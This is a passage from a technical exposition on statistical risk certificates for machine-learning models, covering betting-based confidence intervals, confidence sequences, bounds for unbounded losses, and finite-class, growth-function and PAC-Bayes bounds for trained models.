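| Oracle Bernstein bound; closed form of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | 2.448 | 3.717 |
| Normal quantile | 1.645 | 3.090 |

The closed form removes the 11% gap between Maurer and Pontil's bound and the oracle at δ = 0.05. But the oracle's multiple of the standard error is still 49% larger than the normal quantile, which the central limit theorem gives for large samples. Closing that gap would narrow the interval as much as more than doubling the sample size.

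Bernstein's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary because it relies on an exponential bound. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) compares this bound with the normal tail. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2) divided by √(2π(t² + 1)), and Bernstein's inequality lacks this divisor. At t = 2.448 the exponential is 5% but the normal probability is about 0.7%, so in large samples an oracle certificate with δ = 0.05 fails about one time in 140. Kuchibhotla and Zheng follow Bentkus in replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, which roughly halved the number of samples needed in their experiments.

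Better betting can also tighten the interval. In *STaR-Bets*, Voráček and Orabona (2025) point out that a gambler with a deadline should base each bet on how many rounds remain and by what factor the wealth still has to grow. A gambler who has reached the target should stop, because further bets could only undo that, and one who is far behind near the end should bet aggressively. Their bet uses the formula above, with the remaining number of examples in place of n and the remaining growth factor in place of 1/δ. Applied to Hoeffding's bound, this recalculation never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it.

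It still does not reach the normal width, and Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) identify a reason in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*. In large samples, the recalculated bets succeed whenever the running total crosses a certain barrier before the deadline. Some paths cross the barrier early, then fall back and end with a total that would not count as strong evidence against m. These paths use up part of δ, whereas the most powerful test for normal data depends only on the final total.

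Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas therefore work backwards from that test. Suppose the losses were normal with mean m, and let p be the probability, given the data so far, that the final total will pass the normal cutoff. At the start p is δ, and at the end it is 1 or 0. The gambler bets so that the wealth stays at p/δ, and so finishes with either 1/δ or nothing. The bet that does this is

λ_i = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / ( p√((n − i + 1)v) )

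where φ is the normal density, Φ⁻¹ the normal quantile function and v a variance estimate from the earlier losses. At δ = 0.05 the first bet is 2.06/√(nv), a little more cautious than the 2.45/√(nv) of the closed form. The size then rises when the gambler falls behind and shrinks near the target.

The guarantee holds even though real losses are not normal, because the normal calculation only sets the size of the bets. For the actual wealth, p is δ times the current wealth. A cap on λ_i keeps the wealth from going negative, so Ville's inequality applies at any sample size. For independent losses from one distribution, the interval's width approaches the normal width as n grows. In simulations of 99% intervals for nine distributions, it was within 0.81% of the normal width at a million observations. A version with a randomly lowered threshold came within 0.11%, but it can give two people different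 certificates from the same data. Anyone who redraws the random number until the result looks good also loses the guarantee.

The normal width is a target only for large samples. For 20 mistakes in 1,000 examples, the normal formula gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the error rate, below the exact binomial limit of 2.9%. Certificates computed with the normal formula fail too often when mistakes are rare.

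### Gaffke's interval for independent losses

In 2005 Gaffke proposed a method that gives the exact binomial limit for zero-one losses and also works for graded losses. It adds to the sample one imaginary example with the worst possible loss. It then takes a weighted average of the n + 1 losses, using random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely. The certificate is the level that this average stays below with probability 1 − δ. Gaffke conjectured that the method was valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026.

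*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gaffke's interval also reaches the normal width in large samples. It was the shortest interval in the paper's simulations. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas found that Gaffke's interval was often narrower than their own non-random interval in small samples, but generally wider when the variance was low.

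For the graded loss with average 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, Gaffke's margin on 1,000 examples is about 0.006, a little over a third of Maurer and Pontil's. For the fire alarm with ten false alarms and no missed fire, the certificate is about 9,000 kroner, nearly all of it from the imaginary missed fire. The split-kl inequality gives 11,000 kroner and the empirical Bernstein bound gives 25,900.

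This makes Gaffke's method hard to improve on for a fixed test set of independent examples. But its proof requires independence, so the betting intervals are still the better choice when the losses depend on one another but keep the same expected value.

### When the sample size is not fixed in advance

Someone who monitors a deployed model may want to recompute the certificate after every new example and stop when it is low enough. A certificate for a fixed sample size is not valid when used this way. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of independent losses will at some point differ from its mean by more than any given multiple of σ/√n. So if the margin is a constant multiple of σ/√n, some certificate in the series is almost certain to fail.

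A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them contain the target value. Betting produces one with no extra work, because Ville's inequality already holds for all rounds of the game simultaneously. But the gambler no longer knows the sample size n in advance, so the bets can't be proportional to 1/√n. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead make the i-th bet proportional to 1/√(i ln(i + 1)), which makes the intervals wider.

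The width of a confidence sequence can shrink no faster than √(ln ln n/n). Howard and colleagues achieve this rate by stitching, which means dividing the sample sizes into stretches that grow geometrically, such as 1,000 to 2,000 and 2,000 to 4,000, and giving each stretch its own share of δ. The number of stretches grows only like ln n, so the shares shrink slowly enough that the logarithm of a share's inverse grows like ln ln n. However, constants matter more than rates here. Chugg and Ramdas found that stitching helped only after about a million observations.

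Their own confidence sequence, from December 2025, swaps the roles of the two quantities in Fan's inequality. For a prediction p_i made in advance and any ξ between −1 and 1,

E[ exp( ξ(ℓ_i − R) − ξ²ψ(|ℓ_i − p_i|) ) ] ≤ 1

The size of the bet is now ξ, and it appears outside ψ, only as ξ and ξ². The gambler can therefore spread the starting wealth over all values of ξ, using weights from a truncated normal curve, and the total still leads to a closed formula. Let U be 8 plus the sum of ψ(|ℓ_i − p_i|) over the sample. With the recommended setting, once the sample is large enough the interval is approximately

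R_n ± (2/n) × √( U × [ ln(1/(4δ)) + ½ ln(2U) ] )

Each strategy uses the same ξ for every example, so the interval is centred on the ordinary average. If the expected loss drifts, the interval remains valid for the average of the expected losses so far. The closed form of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas gives early and late examples different weights, and is no longer valid under drift. In one simulation, the expected value dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 after the first tenth of the data. The intervals of Chugg and Ramdas and of Howard and colleagues followed the changing average, but those of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas missed it.

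When the mean was constant, Chugg and Ramdas's intervals were wider than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's closed-form intervals until roughly 500 to 1,000 observations, and narrower after that. They were narrower than Howard and colleagues' intervals except at extremely large sample sizes.

These intervals do poorly when mistakes are rare. If the error rate is 2% and the prediction is accurate, a mistake lies 0.98 from the prediction. It contributes 0.98²/2, or 0.48, to the variance used by an oracle confidence sequence that knows σ, but these intervals use ψ(0.98), which is 2.9. In the limit, they are about 2.4 times as wide as the oracle's. The ratio is about 1.8 for an error rate of 10% and nearly 1 for graded losses that stay close to their mean.

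A 95% interval that is valid at every sample size is wider than one valid only at a fixed sample size. For a loss that is always 0.1 above or below its mean, with equal probability, it extends about 3.1σ/√n to each side at 10,000 observations, compared with 3.0σ/√n for the closed form with a fixed sample size. At a million observations the figures are 3.7 and 2.7, while the normal interval stays at 1.96 throughout. At that point, being free to stop at any time requires about three and a half times as much data as the best methods for a fixed sample size. Someone with a single test set and no plan to extend it has no reason to use the wider interval.

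### Variances and matrices

The same approach also gives bounds on the variance. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas bet on the squared distance of each loss from its prediction. On average, this squared distance equals σ² plus the squared difference between the prediction and the true mean. Since this average is never below the variance, an upper bound needs no correction for the unknown mean, but a lower bound does.

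Other work extends empirical Bernstein bounds to averages of random matrices, such as the covariance matrices behind principal component analysis. Wang and Ramdas's 2025 bound for d × d matrices has ln(2d/δ) in the leading term, compared with ln(2/δ) for a two-sided scalar interval. *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) replaces d with an intrinsic dimension, the sum of the eigenvalues of the variance matrix divided by the largest one. If d is 1,000 but the intrinsic dimension is 5, this reduces the leading width by 29% at δ = 0.05. The new bound also covers operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. In small samples the older bound can be tighter, because the new one also requires estimating the intrinsic dimension.

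## Losses without a fixed range

Nearly all the certificates so far depend on the largest possible loss, but two of the most common losses, squared error and log loss, have no largest value. Squared error is the squared difference between a predicted number and the true one. Log loss, which is usually minimised when training classifiers and language models, is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. It is 0.69 when q is 1/2 and 13.8 when q is one in a million, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero.

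### Why the user has to limit the tail in advance

When losses have no upper limit, a certificate valid for every distribution is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, however well behaved the losses actually are. Suppose one model's loss averages 1, and a second model has the same losses except that one input in 100,000 has a loss of 10 million. The second model's risk is about 101, but a test set of 1,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing no such input, and it then looks just like a test set from the first model. A 95% certificate must be at least 101 in 95% of the second model's test sets, so it must also be at least 101 in at least 94% of the first model's. If the rare loss is 10 billion instead, the first model's certificate has to be above 100,000 just as often. Making the rare loss ever larger and rarer gives the general result.

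Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. It applies to any family of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. Chen (2023) lists these conditions in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* and uses the result to show that non-negative variables have no useful upper bound on their mean without further restrictions.

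Assuming finite variance does not help, because both models above can have finite variance. The user has to supply a numerical limit on the tail before seeing the data. Chugg and Ramdas remark that this information is often unavailable or unrealistic.

### What a sub-Gaussian proxy leaves out

The usual choice for this number is the sub-Gaussian proxy s. The two-sided interval that it gives, known as the Chernoff interval, is

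R_n ± s√( 2 ln(2/δ) / n )

The interval's width depends on s, not on the true standard deviation σ. If s is twice σ, the interval is twice as wide as it would be with σ in place of s, however much data is collected.

Even the best possible proxy can be far above σ. For a zero-one loss with error rate p, *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) gives the smallest valid value, which Kearns and Saul found in 1998:

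s² = (1 − 2p) / ( 2 ln((1 − p)/p) )

At an error rate of 0.01, the sub-Gaussian variance proxy is about 0.107, while the variance is 0.0099. The proxy is therefore nearly eleven times the variance, and the Chernoff interval is 3.3 times as wide as it would be with the standard deviation σ. At an error rate of 0.001, the proxy is 72 times the variance.

The proxy is large because it has to cap the expected value of exp(λ(ℓ − R)) for every λ, including values far larger than anyone would use with 1,000 examples. At λ = 9.2, this expected value is about 90 for the loss with a 1% error rate, compared with 1.5 for a normal variable with the same variance. The λ that suits 1,000 examples is only about 0.8, where the two values are 1.0039 and 1.0030.

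Even for a symmetric variable, the best sub-Gaussian variance proxy can be larger than the variance. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025) covers a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1, with probability p for each of the outer values. Its best proxy equals its variance only if p is at least 1/6.

Some losses have no valid s. If a regression model's errors follow a normal distribution, its absolute error is sub-Gaussian but its squared error is not, because the tail of a squared normal variable shrinks too slowly. Log loss is also not sub-Gaussian when q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, since the loss then follows an exponential distribution.

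### Using the observed variance when only s is known

The calculation with λ = 0.8 suggests that a certificate should depend mostly on the variance when bets are small. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada turned this into an interval in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (November 2026). The user knows s but not σ, and the observed losses determine the leading term of the interval's width.

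Their argument starts from an inequality that holds for every real number u:

exp( u − u²/2 ) ≤ 1 + u + (u₋)³/3

Here u₋ is −u if u is negative and zero otherwise. Let u = λ(ℓ − R), where λ is the bet. Then u has mean zero, and the sub-Gaussian assumption limits the expected value of the last term to about 0.39 s³|λ|³, so the expected value of the left-hand side is at most 1 + 0.39 s³|λ|³. For each example, this argument subtracts λ²(ℓ − R)²/2, which depends on the observed loss, and a cubic correction that contains s, whereas the Chernoff argument subtracts λ²s²/2 regardless of the data.

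To get a closed formula, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada replace the unknown R in the squared distance with the average of the earlier losses, much as the closed-form interval for bounded losses uses a prediction. This raises the constant in the cubic correction from 0.39 to 1, limits the bets to 1/(5s), and adds a small term for the first few examples, when the running average is a poor estimate of R.

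To compute the interval, the user sets aside a pilot sample of about √n examples, which is k = 31 out of 1,000, and calculates its variance v̂ (here with divisor k). With N = n − k examples left, the bet is

λ = √( 2 ln(2/δ) / ( N(v̂ + s²/k) ) )

or 1/(5s) if that is smaller. Let z be the average of the remaining N losses and Q the sum of their squared distances from z. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk lies within r of z, where

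r = ln(2/δ)/(Nλ) + λ(Q + s²H)/(2N) + s³(1 − H/N)λ²

and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 7.5 for N = 969. The first term is the evidence needed to exclude a value at the chosen δ, the second is the observed variance, and the third is the cubic correction. As with the betting intervals for bounded losses, a poor bet only widens the interval, and the losses need not be independent.

The bet λ shrinks like 1/√n, as do the first two terms, which in large samples sum to σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). The cubic correction contains λ², so it shrinks like 1/n and the leading width does not depend on s. Howard and colleagues had used the same inequality in 2020 but absorbed the cubic part into the quadratic one for a more convenient formula. That makes the correction of order s²λ² per example, which adds a multiple of s²λ to the radius. This term shrinks only like 1/√n, so the leading width depends on s.

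In moderate samples, however, the correction is large. For s = 1, σ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the simple rule gives a bet of about 0.16, and the three terms are 0.023, 0.021 and 0.027. Their sum is 0.071, compared with 0.086 for the Chernoff interval. The rule omits the cubic term, so its bet is too large here. A bet of 0.11 would reduce the sum to 0.061.

Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada used a refined bet in their simulations. At n = 1,000, their interval was about 0.77 times as wide as Chernoff's when σ was s/2, and about 0.63 times as wide when σ was s/4. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the ratios were 0.65 and 0.47. When σ equalled s, their interval was 17–19% wider than Chernoff's at n = 1,000 and 10–14% wider at n = 10,000. Offsetting an 18% wider interval takes about 40% more data. At n = 100, the ratio ranged from 0.97 to 1.41, so the Chernoff interval is usually the safer choice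 for samples that small.

These figures include the effect of giving part of δ, about 41% at n = 1,000, to a second interval. This interval adapts the normal-cutoff strategy for bounded losses and reaches the normal width in the limit. It was never the narrower of the two in 450,000 simulated cases, so users with samples of up to 10,000 would do better to leave it out.

Setting s far above σ still enlarges the radius considerably, because the correction depends on the cube of s. With the simple bet at δ = 0.05, the correction exceeds the leading width until N reaches about 7.4 (s/σ)⁶, which is around 470 examples if s is twice σ, 30,000 if it is four times σ, and over seven million if it is ten times σ. A smaller bet reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Even if the observed losses do not vary at all, no choice of bet in this formula brings the radius at n = 1,000 below about 54%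 of the Chernoff radius.

The method also works if the user can bound the expected value of exp(λ(ℓ − R)) only for positive and negative λ near zero. This covers the squared error of a model with normal errors and the log loss of an exponential model, neither of which has a proxy s.

### Moment, variance and kurtosis bounds

Weaker assumptions limit the tail by bounding the average of some power of the loss. The table compares what the user must know in advance and what determines the leading term of the bound's width.

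| Assumption | Known in advance | Leading width depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, Chernoff interval | s | s |
| Sub-Gaussian, observed variance | s | σ |
| Moment of order p above two | p and a bound on the average of \|ℓ − R\|^p | σ |
| Kurtosis | a bound K on the average of (ℓ − R)⁴/σ⁴ | σ |
| Variance only, Catoni's estimator | a bound v on σ² | v |

Given a bound on a moment of order p > 2, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada replace the cubic correction with one of order |λ|^q, where q is the smaller of p and 3. Since q is above 2, the correction still shrinks faster than the variance term and does not affect the leading term of the interval's width. The squared distances in this version contain the unknown mean, so the user first computes a rough interval from the moment bound and then narrows it.

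When only a bound on the variance is known, the observed variance can hardly tighten a certificate. Suppose the variance is at most v and all 1,000 losses in a sample are zero. The loss could still be about 18√v with probability just under 0.003, and zero otherwise. This distribution has variance v and mean about 0.055√v, and slightly more than 5% of samples from it contain only zeros. A 95% certificate must therefore be at least 0.055√v for such a sample. The best general margin that ignores the observed variance is about 0.077√v, so an observed variance of zero can reduce it by at most 29%. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses a similar pair of two-point distributions to prove that no estimator can have an error of smaller order than σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with variance σ².

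The plain average does not achieve that order. If only the variance is known, its guaranteed error is essentially Chebyshev's, σ/√(nδ), which at δ = 0.001 is 32 standard errors. Catoni's estimator, from *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010), reduces this to about 4 by limiting the influence of extreme losses. It is the number θ that solves

Σ φ( α(ℓ_i − θ) ) = 0

where φ is an increasing function that stays between −ln(1 − x + x²/2) and ln(1 + x + x²/2). With φ(x) = x the solution would be the ordinary average. But Catoni's φ grows only logarithmically, so a loss with x = 1,000 contributes no more than about 13 to the sum.

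The proof also relies on the logarithm, because it keeps the exponential of φ(x) to at most 1 + x + x²/2, whose expected value depends only on the mean and variance of the loss. α then has the same role as the bet in the closed-form interval for bounded losses, and the best choice of α gives a margin of about √(2v ln(1/δ)/n). This is the first term of the oracle Bernstein bound with v in place of σ², and there is no range term. The blog post *A Variance only Deviation Bound* presents this as a result its writer had not believed possible, because an unbiased average is too sensitive to outliers. Catoni's estimator avoids this sensitivity by accepting a small bias.

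The user needs v both to choose α and to compute the margin. If v is four times the true variance, the margin is twice as wide as necessary. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) applies the estimator to the slot-machine problem and requires an upper limit on the variance of every machine's payoffs. The median-of-means estimator splits the sample into groups and takes the median of their averages. Computing it doesn't require v, but its margin still depends on σ and has worse constants. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) extends Catoni's estimator to losses with infinite variance, for which the user needs a bound on a moment of order between one and two. The error then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With a moment of order 1.5, for example, it shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

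Assuming a bound K on the kurtosis has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the loss. *Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) widens the usual normal interval to allow for the average not being exactly normal. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the difference between the distribution of the standardized average and the normal distribution to 0.469 K^(3/4)/√n, and a refinement gives a smaller limit in larger samples. The paper adds this limit, and a smaller allowance for the estimated variance, to the level of the normal quantile. If the sample is too small, the level reaches 1 or more, where there is no quantile, and the method gives no interval.

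Some confidence levels are unattainable even with thousands of observations. Derumigny and colleagues suggest bounding the kurtosis by K = 9, which covers the normal, logistic and Laplace distributions and equals the kurtosis of an exponential distribution. In their simulations with K = 9 and 5,000 observations, a 90% confidence level was attainable but 95% was not. The 90% interval contained the mean 98.1% of the time, so it was much wider than necessary. With 200,000 observations, an optimised version of the interval still had 91% coverage.

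K = 9 is also too low for some ordinary losses. The squared error of a model with normal errors has a kurtosis of 15, which roughly doubles the sample size needed. A zero-one loss with a 1% error rate has a kurtosis of 98. For zero-one losses, K = 9 holds only if the error rate is at least 9%. Derumigny and colleagues prove that no interval for zero-one losses is both valid at every sample size and uniformly exact in the limit. Neither a kurtosis bound nor a sub-Gaussian bound implies the other. Every zero-one loss has a sub-Gaussian proxy of at most 1/2, but its kurtosis can be arbitrarily large.

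### Clipping and the expected excess

One can also replace every loss above a cutoff B with B. The clipped loss lies between 0 and B, so all the earlier certificates apply after dividing it by B. But they certify only the expected clipped loss, and the true risk is higher by the expected value of max(ℓ − B, 0).

The data can limit how often losses exceed B, but not by how much. If none of 1,000 losses exceeds B, the exact binomial limit shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of future losses will. To certify the full risk, the user again needs an assumption about the tail. In an appendix, Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada give a limit on the excess for any moment bound. For example, if the average squared loss is at most M, the expected excess is at most M/(4B).

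For a log loss that is exponentially distributed with mean 1, clipping at B = 10 lowers the mean by only 0.00005. But someone who knows only that the loss has a second moment of at most 2 has to allow for 0.05, and someone who knows only that its fourth moment is at most 24 has to allow for 0.0025. Raising B reduces these allowances but loosens the rest of the certificate. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term of Maurer and Pontil's bound is 0.0086B, which is 0.086 at B = 10.

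For independent losses, clipping gives the narrowest of these intervals. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada clip losses at a distance of 2s√(ln(n + 1)) from each candidate mean, which is 5.3s for 1,000 examples, add an allowance for the part clipped off, and apply Gaffke's method. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the allowance is less than a millionth of s. In simulations with normal losses, the 95% interval at n = 1,000 was 0.45 times as wide as Chernoff's when σ was s/2, and 0.80 times as wide even when σ equalled s. Finding the endpoints requires a numerical search, which took about 0.14 seconds per interval.

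### Which assumptions can be checked

A test set cannot confirm any of these tail limits, because a loss too rare to appear in the sample can violate them. Bahadur and Savage's result holds for the same reason. A test set can only provide evidence against the limits. For example, if s is a valid proxy, the probability that any of 1,000 losses exceeds the risk by more than 5s is below 0.4%, so a loss that large is a good reason to reject s.

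Derumigny and colleagues note that their interval loses its finite-sample guarantee if K, the limit on kurtosis, is replaced by the sample kurtosis. They suggest multiplying the estimate by 1 + M/√n for some constant M as a practical precaution, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. A sample that misses the rare large losses has both a low kurtosis and a low variance, so the kurtosis estimate is most misleading when the variance is also underestimated.

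If the true values lie in a known interval and the model's predictions are clipped to it, the squared error has a known maximum. If the only randomness is normal noise added to an input, and the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance the input moves, then c times the noise's standard deviation is a valid proxy. But for a large neural network, the c that can be proved is often far too large to be useful.

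For log loss, the simplest solution is to change the predictor by mixing its probabilities with a uniform distribution. Some certificates for language models also use this method. If a classifier with ten labels gives the uniform distribution a weight of 0.001, every label has a probability of at least 0.0001. The loss is then at most about 9.2, and mixing raises the loss on any example by at most about 0.001. The certificate covers the full risk of the modified classifier with no assumption about the tail, whereas clipping the original classifier's loss would leave the expected amount above the clipping threshold uncertified.

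## Bounds for a model chosen by training

The certificates so far apply to a predictor fixed before the test data arrived. Training searches many candidates for one with a low loss on the data, and a low loss can come from luck as well as accuracy.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess labels by tossing coins, so each has a true error rate of 50%, and someone tests them all on the same 100 examples. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's certificate for a given classifier is below 50% only if that classifier makes at most 37 mistakes, which happens with probability 0.6%. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does this well is 99.8%, so whoever picks the best one gets a false certificate almost every time.

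One remedy is to compute the certificate on data that was not used to choose the model. The other is to use a bound that holds for all candidates at once, and therefore for the chosen one.

### Held-out data and cross-validation

After training on one part of the data, the user can compute any of the earlier certificates on the rest, however complicated the training was. The model learns nothing from the held-out examples, though, and Seldin notes that there is no accepted rule for how many to hold out. One held-out example is too few to estimate anything, and holding out all but one leaves a single training example, so the classifier always predicts the same label.

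Cross-validation uses all the data for both training and testing. It splits the data into K folds, trains K models on all folds but one, and tests each model on the fold it has not seen. The K scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap. With ten folds, any two models share eight ninths of their training data. Gorriz therefore warns against putting fold scores into an empirical Bernstein formula as if they were independent observations. If the errors of ten scores have a correlation of 0.5, the ten carry only as much information as 1.8 independent scores. The average score also estimates the average risk of the K models, not the risk of the model people usually deploy, which is trained on all the data. Seldin calls standard cross-validation a fairly robust heuristic without theoretical guarantees.

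In K-fold cross-validation, each fold is a valid held-out set for the model trained on the other folds. If each fold's certificate is computed with failure probability δ/K, all K certificates hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Their average then certifies a predictor that picks one of the K models at random for each input. But each certificate uses only n/K examples. With 1,000 examples, ten folds and δ = 0.05, the last term of Maurer and Pontil's bound is 0.14.

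### A finite number of candidates

If there are M candidates and each certificate fails with probability at most δ/M, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Maurer and Pontil apply this to their bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate f satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √( 2V_n(f) ln(2M/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2M/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With a million candidates, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein margin for a candidate with a sample standard deviation of 0.1 is 0.0059 + 0.0041, or about 0.010. Hoeffding's bound with the same correction gives a margin of 0.029. For a single predictor fixed in advance, the margins would be 0.0036 and 0.012, so searching through a million candidates multiplies the empirical Bernstein margin by 2.8 and the Hoeffding margin by 2.4.

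In practice, the finite set of candidates is often a group of trained models compared on a validation set. Suppose the best of 20 models makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 validation examples. Its certificate is 5.2%, compared with 4.1% for a model fixed in advance. Alternatively, one can choose the model on 500 of the examples and certify it on the other 500. If it makes ten mistakes on the second half, its certificate is 5.4%, so the two methods perform about equally well here.

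*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses the finite bound to choose a threshold from a grid of m values so that the expected loss stays below a target. It uses the largest standard deviation on the grid to compute every margin, so thresholds with less variable losses don't get smaller margins. The paper also states its bound as two-sided with ln(2m/δ), but Maurer and Pontil's theorem is one-sided. A two-sided version needs ln(3m/δ), for the reason Audibert gave.

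As the number of candidates M increases, the first term of the margin grows like the square root of ln M, as Hoeffding's margin does, but the second grows like ln M. Once ln(M/δ)/n is above about 0.09, Hoeffding's bound is tighter even for a candidate whose losses never vary.

Maurer and Pontil's bound can be looser than Hoeffding's when the candidates are pieces of text. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI research agents that test one idea after another on the same validation set. The agent must send its result in a message of at most B tokens (words or fragments of words), and a second system rebuilds the predictor from the message and the training data alone. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the number of possible predictors, M, is at most |V|^(B+1). For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 10,000 validation examples, this limit gives ln M of about 1,163.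 Hoeffding's margin is then 0.24, and Maurer and Pontil's is at least 0.27.

The user can also give the candidates unequal shares of δ, as long as the shares are fixed before the validation data arrive. The bound for a candidate with share p then has ln(1/p) in place of ln M. The paper suggests setting p to the probability of the message under a language model. If that probability is e^(−2) per token on average, ln(1/p) falls to 200 for a 100-token message. At a standard deviation of 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is then 0.10 and the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.07. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise points out that there are so many possible prompts that equal shares can make the bound for an optimised prompt useless in small samples.

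Maurer and Pontil also suggest combining the two remedies. Some methods produce a predictor that depends on only d of the n examples, so the other n − d can test it. The user does not know in advance which d examples these will be, so the bound has to cover every subset of that size. The logarithm of the number of these subsets is at most d ln(en/d), which is 144 for d = 20 and n = 10,000. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is then 0.052, compared with 0.086 from Hoeffding's bound.

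### Infinitely many candidates

Most models have real-valued weights, so the number of candidates is infinite, but on a finite sample many of them have almost the same losses. Take any 2n examples and write each predictor's losses as a list of 2n numbers. A growth function N counts how many lists are enough for every predictor's list to lie within 1/n of one of them in every position, for the worst choice of examples. For n of at least 16, Maurer and Pontil prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

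R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √( 18V_n(f) ln(10N/δ) / n ) + 15 ln(10N/δ) / (n − 1)

A classifier that diagnoses a disease whenever a blood test exceeds some threshold can label 2n patients in at most 2n + 1 ways as the threshold moves, so N is at most 20,001 for n = 10,000. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 0.039. If the user had fixed 20,001 thresholds in advance, the finite bound would give a margin of 0.0084. The first bound's larger constants account for nearly all of the difference.

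The double-sample proof of these bounds replaces the unknown risk with a single-predictor bound computed on a hypothetical second sample of n examples. For any one predictor, this second-sample bound is above the true risk more than half the time. So if some predictor's risk exceeds its certificate on the real sample, there is at least an even chance that its second-sample bound also exceeds that certificate. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at most twice the probability that some predictor's second-sample bound exceeds its certificate.

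Maurer and Pontil next fix the 2n examples as n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member belongs to which sample. This changes no probabilities, because all the examples come from the same distribution. Only N lists of losses now matter, up to a small rounding error. For each list, they show that a disagreement has probability at most 5e^(−t), where t is the logarithm in the bound. Doubling this gives the 10 in front of N.

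The single-predictor bound contains √2 times the standard deviation. Moving from one sample to the average over all coin tosses adds another √2 to this coefficient, and moving from that average to the other sample adds a third, for a total of 3√2, or √18. The coefficients of the last terms add up to 11, and the rounding error raises this to 15.

Variance-sensitive bounds for infinite classes predate this result. In *Local Rademacher Complexities* (2005), Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson measured the size of a class by how closely its losses can match random signs. Their basic inequality depends on the largest variance in the class, so they applied it to subsets near the best predictor, where the variance of the difference in loss is often small.

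### PAC-Bayes bounds

A growth function depends on the whole class, including predictors that training would never choose. PAC-Bayes bounds depend instead on how much training changes a distribution over predictors. The user fixes the initial distribution π, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution ρ, and each prediction uses a fresh draw from ρ. The bound limits R(ρ), the average risk of predictors drawn from ρ. Its complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over predictors h drawn from ρ.

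If π is uniform over M candidates and ρ always picks the same candidate, the divergence is ln M, as in the finite bound. If ρ is uniform over the best 1% of candidates, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6, for any M.

The proof uses an inequality that holds for every function g of a predictor and the sample:

E_ρ[g] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(g)]

The last term does not contain ρ, so a single application of Markov's inequality covers every ρ that training might produce. The choice of g determines the bound. One choice gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which is the kl inequality for randomised predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

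kl(R_n(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

This treats graded losses as if they were zero-one losses. Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013), in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, used the sample variance instead. They first apply the PAC-Bayes argument to Maurer and Pontil's self-bounding property. Let V_n(ρ) be the average sample variance under ρ, and let K be KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2ν/δ). The average true variance is then at most

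V̄ = V_n(ρ) + (1 + c)√( V_n(ρ)K / (2(n − 1)) ) + 2cK/(n − 1)

or 1/4 if that is smaller. A second PAC-Bayes argument then gives

R(ρ) ≤ R_n(ρ) + (1 + c)√( (e − 2)V̄K / n )

or a margin of 2K/n when K is larger than (e − 2)V̄n. The best size of bet λ differs from one ρ to another, so Tolstikhin and Seldin prepare a grid of bets, each c times the one before. The number ν, which differs slightly between the two formulas, is the number of bets in the grid. With their choice of c = 1.15, the leading constant is 29% larger than Maurer and Pontil's √2.

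According to Tolstikhin and Seldin, their bound can be much tighter than PAC-Bayes-kl when the average sample variance is below about 0.7 times the average loss. For zero-one losses it has no real advantage. With a divergence of 18 and either 1,000 or 4,000 examples, the ratio of the two margins ranged from just above 0.3 to just above 2.5, depending on the loss and its variance.

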